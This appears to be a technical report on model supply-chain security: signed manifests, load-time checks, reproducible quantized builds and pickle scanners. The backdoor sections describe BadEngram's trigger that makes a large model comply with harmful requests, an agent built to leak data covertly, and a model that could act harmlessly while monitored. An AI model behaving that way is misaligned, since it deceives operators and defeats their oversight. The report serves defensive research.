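None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information, but 148 lacked only a record of the software and its environment. That count is an upper bound because it includes repositories whose original full-precision weights are published only in the parent model's repository. Excluding them reduces the count to 111.

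GGUF has no field for the compiler or its settings, so publishers could have recorded them only in the model card, the page that describes a model. Nineteen cards included the llama.cpp release, but none included the compiler or the processor type.

#### Two missing settings

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files, two from each of four repositories belonging to one publisher that disclosed more than most others.

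| Information used | Files rebuilt exactly on x86 | Files rebuilt exactly on ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The published files and the model card | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing settings | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The first missing setting is the precision of each tensor. A label such as Q4_K_M names a standard 4-bit recipe, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. In three of the models, between 75 and 100 tensors differed from the recipe. The finished file's header lists each tensor's precision, so a rebuilder can copy it from there.

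The second is a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both in one instruction and round once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0088.

The difference matters because the converter stores weights in small blocks, each with a shared scale. It tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error, so a tiny rounding difference can change which scale it picks, which may then change the numbers stored in that block. ARM compilers usually merge the two operations, but llama.cpp's recent standard builds for x86 do not.

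Turning contraction off made the 4-bit files identical on both types of processor. It had almost no effect on quality in the one model that Liu and Tsai tested. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still did not turn contraction off by default.

The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release whose code was tailored to the machine it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none matched. On ARM, two more files failed because blocks of zeros were encoded differently, although their numerical values were the same.

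#### What an operator can use

Even a successful rebuild would not pass check 3 as it stands. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, because the converter writes the calibration file's local path into the header. Two untampered copies can therefore have identical weights but different SHA-256 digests. A gate that relies on rebuilding needs a digest of the tensor data, or a rule for clearing such fields before hashing. It also needs a separate check on the rest of the header, which holds settings that affect how the model runs.

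Anyone rebuilding the model also needs the publisher's own calibration file. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and software release. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

Liu and Tsai found a way to exploit a gate that accepts small differences between the two copies. They edited the numbers that represent one word in a model with 1.5 billion weights, keeping every edit too small for their statistical tests to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried, which is enough to show that a gate needs an exact match.

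One proposal is for whoever converts a model to sign a manifest recording the recipe, the environment, and digests of the original weights and calibration data. Independent rebuilders could then publish their results in a public log. Until publishers do this, operators can verify the original release, convert it on a machine they control, and sign the result with their own key. The load gate then checks the converted file against the operator's manifest.

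The result of 0 out of 198 reflects missing records, but a rebuilder can still succeed by guessing the environment, as happened with three of the 4-bit files in the trial. The survey covers only popular public repositories, so it cannot show whether companies that convert their own models more often keep complete build records or none.

### Files outside the signed set

A release can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Many applications pass a user's question through a wrapper, which is a template or script that builds the prompt and tidies the answer. The wrapper often reads its settings from a separate metadata file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, tests what happens when a publisher signs the weights but not the wrapper or the metadata file.

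The researchers hid a marker in a wrapper and stored two digests in the metadata: a keyed digest of the marker and a digest of the wrapper's own text. When the program ran, the wrapper recomputed both. If they matched, it altered the model's answer, for instance by adding a banner. Neither file contains the whole condition, so someone who inspects only one may see nothing wrong.

The experiment covered 15 language and vision-language models, with five in the main comparison. Without any defence, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With Sigstore signatures on everything except the wrapper and metadata, it still appeared in 75% to 82%.

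The attack kept working despite that drop, which is not evidence of partial protection. A signature that does not cover the wrapper cannot affect whether the wrapper runs, and the paper attributes values below 100% to differences in formatting, parsing and filtering.

Signing the wrapper and metadata as well would stop the attack, although the researchers derived this from the design and did not measure it. The gate must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer, because the attacker in their scenario could sign the altered copy with a different key.

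For release 7, the publisher should list any prompt template or output script in the manifest alongside `config.json`. If the wrapper belongs to the customer's own application, the publisher's signature cannot cover it, so the customer has to sign and verify that code separately.

The experiment is limited evidence about real deployments. The wrapper needs the attacker's secret key while it runs, so the attacker must first place that key on the victim's machine. The tests used harmless changes and did not include production platforms. The paper shows that the weakness can be exploited, but not how common it is, because it does not count how many publishers leave wrappers unsigned.

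### The same weights under different labels

In the Pythia case, the files were intact but mislabeled. EleutherAI released the Pythia family of language models with copies saved at many points in training so that researchers could study how models develop. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used six model sizes and eight training checkpoints of each. Before any experiment, Xun's program hashed the weights and required each model's digests to differ from one checkpoint to the next.

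The 2.8-billion-weight model failed. In one widely copied version, checkpoints with different labels held the same weights. A report on EleutherAI's GitHub page in March 2026 described identical files for steps 0 to 6,300 of training. Someone using those files to study early training would have seen no change in the model and might have mistaken that for a finding. Xun switched to a version with the correct weights.

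Simpler checks would have missed the fault, because checkpoints of one model are normally the same size and each of these files would have loaded without an error.

A signature would have exposed the mistake if EleutherAI had signed the correct files and a later copy had mixed them up, because the digests would not have matched the manifest. If the files had been mixed up before signing, every signature would have verified, because EleutherAI would have signed them that way.

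The manifests would still have made the mistake easy to find, since two of them would have listed the same digest for different training steps. A load gate can make the same comparison by keeping the digests of releases it has accepted. If release 8 arrives with the same `encoder.pt` as release 7, the gate should alert the operator rather than refuse the load, because the publisher may have changed only `labels.npy` or `config.json`.

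Xun found one fault in one family of public models, which is too little to estimate how often labels are wrong. A company's own training system could save the same weights twice under different names, and staff would be unlikely to notice unless they compared the digests.

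## What attack studies show about signed but harmful models

Signature checks pass a model that was already harmful when its publisher signed it, just as they would pass checkpoints mislabelled before signing. An operator who loads release 7 needs four separate things to be true:

- The files are exactly the ones that someone signed.
- That signer is the expected publisher.
- Loading the files runs no hostile code.
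- The model behaves well once it is running.

Checks 2 and 3 establish that the files are unchanged and the signer is right. Checks 6 and 7 make it less likely that a file can run hostile code. Nothing in the gate examines behaviour. Suppose release 7 goes wrong in one of these ways:

| What happened | Files unchanged | Expected signer | No hostile code on loading | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
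| A mirror changed some weights after signing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The publisher signed an `encoder.pt` from a public site that exploits an unpublished PyTorch flaw | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| The publisher built release 7 on a public model with hidden harmful behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The gate blocks the copy from the mirror and loads the other two. The results would be the same if a dishonest publisher had produced those two releases on purpose.

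### A backdoor in six tensors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that chosen inputs trigger. *BadEngram*, a September 2026 paper from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, showed that changing a tiny part of a very large language model is enough to plant one.

Some recent language models store part of what they have learned in a large table. Short runs of words in the prompt determine which rows the model reads, and a small group of extra weights controls how much of the result enters the main computation. The researchers changed only this memory system.

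The researchers began with a small model of 14.2 million weights that sorts sequences into five classes. When the input contained a trigger (a fixed run of tokens), the altered model chose the attacker's class 96.6% of the time. Without the trigger, it chose that class for the same inputs 0.1% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. When the researchers left the trigger in the input but replaced the values read from memory with clean ones, the attack's success rate fell to 0.15%, so the backdoor in this model worked through the memory.

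They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights that came out in August 2026. They altered six tensors, which hold 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model. The aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained one altered model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested it on requests held back from training. The table gives the share of requests that the model complied with:

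| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and a person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers disagreed with it twice. Without the trigger, the altered model complied no more often than the original, so an operator who tested it with harmful requests would have found nothing wrong. The altered model got 84 of 100 factual questions right and the original got 87, a difference that could be due to chance.

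#### The verifier and its limit

The researchers also wrote a verifier that compares the checkpoint with a signed manifest before the model loads. It accepted the original Qwen checkpoint, but after the attack it rejected the checkpoint and flagged exactly the six altered tensors.

The verifier was certain to refuse the altered model, because changing any byte changes a digest. The trial therefore shows that the software works, but not that it can recognise a backdoor. The list of altered tensors is more useful, because it narrows an investigator's search from 176 billion weights to six tensors. To produce that list, a verifier needs a digest for each tensor. One digest per file, as in release 7's manifest, would show only that `encoder.pt` had changed.

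The manifest also has to cover the whole model. The attack on Qwen changed neither the main network nor the memory table, so a verifier that checked only those parts would have accepted the altered model.

The researchers say the verifier's main limit is that it passes models that were already malicious when the publisher signed them, and models signed after an intruder has taken over the publisher's signing or build system.

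#### Why a tensors-only format does not help

The altered Qwen model was a GGUF file, so it contained no code. The researchers compared it with the original, tensor by tensor, and found the same tensors and identical metadata. Only the numbers inside the six altered tensors differed. A parser would not reject such a file, because each altered number is a valid weight.

Replacing `encoder.pt` with a safetensors file would therefore do nothing about a backdoor, which works through the model's ordinary arithmetic. Neither would `weights_only=True`.

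### Testing behaviour before approval

The publisher could test the model before signing it, or the operator could test it before approving the release, but a test finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger or something close to it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an AI agent whose weights make it covertly leak data. During training, the researchers' own test at first passed a model whose behaviour depended on the prompt's wording, because every test prompt had the same style. They recommend that tests vary at least the wording, the tools available to the agent and the point in the conversation.

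Comparing weights is more reliable when a trusted original exists, as it did for Qwen. It helps less if the publisher made release 7 by further training a public model, because ordinary training can change every tensor. Tools that trace a model's ancestry from its metadata and weights don't test whether it is harmful. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that "attribution is not a certificate of benign behavior", and that an odd output does not prove malicious intent.

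*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably find, even with full access to the weights. The trainer keeps a secret list of numbers. Adding it to any input changes the input greatly but barely changes the network's output, so the trainer could disguise an input that the network ought to treat differently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find two such different inputs with nearly the same output in a practical amount of time.

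The proof relies on honest and backdoored training being almost equally likely to produce any given set of weights. If the two distributions differ by 1%, a detector given an honest or backdoored network at random classifies it correctly at most 50.5% of the time, however much computing power it has.

The result covers only networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers that compress the input, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. The proof rules out a general method for certifying any network from its weights, but it does not show that a backdoor in release 7 would be undetectable, because ordinary language models train their first layer.

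Behaviour tests are still worth requiring. The publisher can sign the results together with the release's root digest, and the gate can reject any release that lacks signed results. The tests would catch faults that appear on ordinary inputs, such as a bad conversion or a mislabelled checkpoint, but not a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger.

### What scanners miss

Testing whether a file runs hostile code is easier than testing how a model behaves, because the code has to be in the file or reachable from it. Static scanners flag suspicious imports and calls in a pickle without running it.

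*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the security training organisation SANS, tested whether a company could use static scanning to decide which outside models to admit to its internal store. Nice ran four tools on clean and poisoned files in three common formats. Some tools flagged harmless models, and others missed poisoned files in certain formats. Nice concludes that a pass/fail rule based on one tool is brittle.

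In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) used an analysis tool called PickleCloak to look for gaps in four scanners. They found 22 routes by which five popular libraries can end up unpickling a model file, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. They also found 133 existing functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of the resulting files. They reported the gaps to the developers.

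Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, added hostile code to 1,000 harmless models in each of three ways. They ran five open-source tools on the 3,000 altered models and on 3,000 unaltered ones.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Inspects the file | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Inspects the file | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Inspects the file | 3,000 | 2,834 |
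| PyTorch's restricted mode | Refuses functions outside its allowlist | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches it | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling flagged every harmful model, but this is of little use because it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. ModelTracer did well, but it has to load a file to check it, so it cannot be used as a pre-load check on the production server.

Each attack was tested on 1,000 files with five tools, and the most evasive of the three went undetected in 3,140 of its 5,000 tests (63%). The other two had evasion rates of 42% and 41%. These rates are averages across the tools, so adding a scanner that caught nothing would raise all three.

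Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded samples to four hubs, and report that the attacks evaded ten scanners and all four hubs. Five of the ten scanners are part of Hugging Face's checks. The most evasive attack passed all five, but one of them marked the other two attacks as suspicious. Results from the other three hubs are weak evidence about scanners, because OpenCSG's scanner did not examine the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for model files.

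Restricted mode stopped every sample of the two less evasive attacks but only 39 of the 1,000 samples of the third. That attack works only if the victim first installs a Python package from the attacker, so the server already has hostile software on it. The result therefore shows that the gate depends on the integrity of the installed packages, not that a checkpoint alone can defeat restricted mode. The operator should install packages from a fixed list, never from instructions that come with a model, and extend the ownership check to the Python environment. Pradhan and colleagues found package lists in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face.

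They also ran 57 of PickleCloak's samples through the same tools, some months after Liu and colleagues disclosed them. PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan none, but restricted mode rejected all 57. An allowlist does not need updating for each new dangerous function, because it blocks everything not listed.

#### False alarms and a newer scanner

PickleScan flagged none of the harmless models in Pradhan and colleagues' test but 25.1% of the 706 harmless models in *DITTO*'s test. Much of the gap is probably due to how the models were chosen, because Pradhan and colleagues used models that Hugging Face's scanners, which include a version of PickleScan, had already passed.

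DITTO tries to reduce both missed malicious files and false alarms by tracing what a pickle would do with each function it imports, without running the dangerous steps. Two models can import the same function, one to rebuild a layer and the other to cause harm, and a scanner that checks only names treats them alike. On the researchers' own benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO missed no malicious files in three runs and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. Independent testers have not yet had the chance to study DITTO and build files to evade it, as Liu and colleagues did with older scanners.

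A scanner alarm is a reason for a load gate to refuse the file until someone investigates, but a clean scan does not justify skipping any other check or relaxing `weights_only=True`. The scanner is most useful to the publisher, who can run it before signing to avoid putting a hostile file from a public site into release 7.

### A loader with a policy for each library

Restricted mode blocks many legitimate models, which tempts users to turn it off. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to address this problem. It analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to determine which functions a genuine model of that type needs, then writes a policy. When the program loads a file, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and refuses calls outside the policy. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object that raises an error only when the program tries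 to use it, so harmless leftovers from training do not stop the model from loading.

Kellas and colleagues tested it on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious files:

| Tool | Harmless models accepted | Malicious files stopped |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 |

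The PickleBall study counted a harmless model as accepted only if it loaded and gave the same output as with ordinary pickle. Of the 51 harmless models that failed this test, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library whose files use inconsistent names for the same code. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 models (96%) from the other 14 libraries. It loaded 17 of 18 models for flair, the language library that turns restricted mode off, while restricted mode loaded none.

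PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds per library to write a policy, and enforcing one added 0.42 milliseconds to a load. Five of the 16 libraries needed small manual edits before PickleBall could analyze them. A later team repeated the comparison on nearly the same files and got similar results. In that test, PickleBall stopped every malicious file but also refused 20.5% of the harmless ones.

The 84 malicious files all called functions that no policy allowed, so the test did not cover attacks built from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out. For most libraries the policy permits 61 functions, although the models call only two. Kellas and colleagues also assume that the installed libraries are genuine, and they do not address backdoors in the weights.

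Release 7 does not need PickleBall because restricted mode accepts its `encoder.pt`, an ordinary checkpoint. An operator whose models fail under restricted mode could use PickleBall in step 7 instead of `weights_only=False`.

### Watching a model run

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents MOAT, a method that examines what an attack does to the computer, whereas a scanner has to recognise how the attack is written. MOAT records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, and translates them into actions such as reading a particular file or opening a network connection. Loading a model and running it each have a short list of expected actions, and MOAT reports anything else.

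The method works because models behave far more alike than other programs do. Two PyTorch models load through the same code, whereas a text editor and a web browser have little in common. The lists came from 600 generated models and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and contain only 27 different entries across five combinations of framework and phase.

MOAT detected all 31 sample attacks, including one that exploited CVE-2025-32434, the PyTorch flaw that let attackers bypass restricted mode. That attack took effect when the model ran rather than when it loaded, so a monitor that stopped after loading would have missed it.

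Digregorio and colleagues then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, leaving out 10,815 that needed extra software. MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody inspected the files that MOAT passed, so the trial measures false alarms but not misses. It also shows that malicious files are rare. DITTO, with its false-alarm rate of 0.7%, would produce about 546 false alarms on the same collection, roughly 24 for every malicious file that MOAT found.

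In a comparison on 334 files, MOAT made no errors under the researchers' own labels. Under the earlier labels, it missed 21 of 80 malicious files. The researchers had relabelled these as harmless because 18 only print a message or do something similar and the other three never cause damage. A load gate should follow the earlier labels, because a checkpoint doesn't need to run code that prints a message, and its maker could have put a damaging command in the same place.

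MOAT has to run the file, so it cannot replace a check before loading. It belongs on an isolated machine where a team examines a new model, like the sandbox in Tan and colleagues' promotion gate. The current version records violations but does not stop them, and it has no defence against a model that detects the monitoring and acts harmlessly until it reaches production. It would also miss the *BadEngram* backdoor, which does harm through the model's answers and needs no unusual system call.

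### What a signature adds when the model is harmful

Advocates of signing can argue that a signature makes the signer accountable, narrows the group of people who can attack, and speeds up recall, without claiming that it makes a model safe. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of AI coding tools, recommends signing weights and training data so that platforms can verify which checkpoint they run, though it accepts that backdoors are hard to find and even harder to remove.

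#### Accountability

Under CoSAI's claimant model, a publisher that signs a false claim loses trust, but only after somebody discovers the harm. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a malicious trainer would want to avoid discovery, and they prove that for some networks the trainer can. Even after discovery, the signature does not identify who is responsible. A backdoored release 7 could have been signed by a dishonest publisher, an honest publisher that built on a poisoned model, or a thief with the publisher's key.

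The accountability a signature provides also depends on who signed. A company with customers and a reputation has far more to lose from a harmful release than someone who opened an account that morning. A signature makes it easier to hold the signer to account when it covers a claim that others can test, such as the signed conversion recipe that Liu and Tsai describe. A successful rebuild shows that the person who converted the model followed the recipe, but it doesn't show that the calibration data were harmless.

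#### Fewer possible attackers

The claim that signing limits who can replace a model holds up best. Without a signature, anyone who can write to the hub, a mirror, the company's storage or the network path can replace a release with a backdoored copy. These replacements all fail if the release is signed and a check before loading requires the expected signer, as the *BadEngram* verifier demonstrated. The attacker then has to compromise the publisher's staff, keys or build system, or an outside input the publisher uses.

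A publisher that trains on web text or starts from a public model takes in contributions from strangers before it signs anything, so a careless publisher can pass on an outsider's backdoor with a valid signature. Signing the training data would record which data the publisher used, which could help an investigator later, but it would not remove a poisoned document.

#### Faster recall

Signing helps an operator find and withdraw a bad model once somebody knows it is bad. If each server logs the digests it accepts, the operator can take just minutes to list every server that loaded release 7.

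The time before discovery is usually the longer part. Suppose a researcher finds the backdoor 90 days after release, the revocation takes one day to reach a server, and the server next restarts 14 days later:

> 90 + 1 + 14 = 105 days of exposure

Better distribution of revocation lists can shorten only the last 15 days. The 14 days of waiting happen because check 4 runs only when a server loads a model, so a model already in memory keeps answering requests after it is revoked. The operator can remove most of that delay by adding a small task to the gate that compares the running release with each new revocation list and stops the model on a match.

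Stopping release 7 leaves the server without a model. Release 6 may be sound, but check 5 rejects it because the stored release number is 7, and lowering that number by hand would reopen the server to rollback attacks. The publisher should prepare to reissue the last good weights under a higher number. If release 6 is clean, the publisher can reissue its `encoder.pt` as release 8, with a new manifest and signature, as soon as it withdraws release 7.
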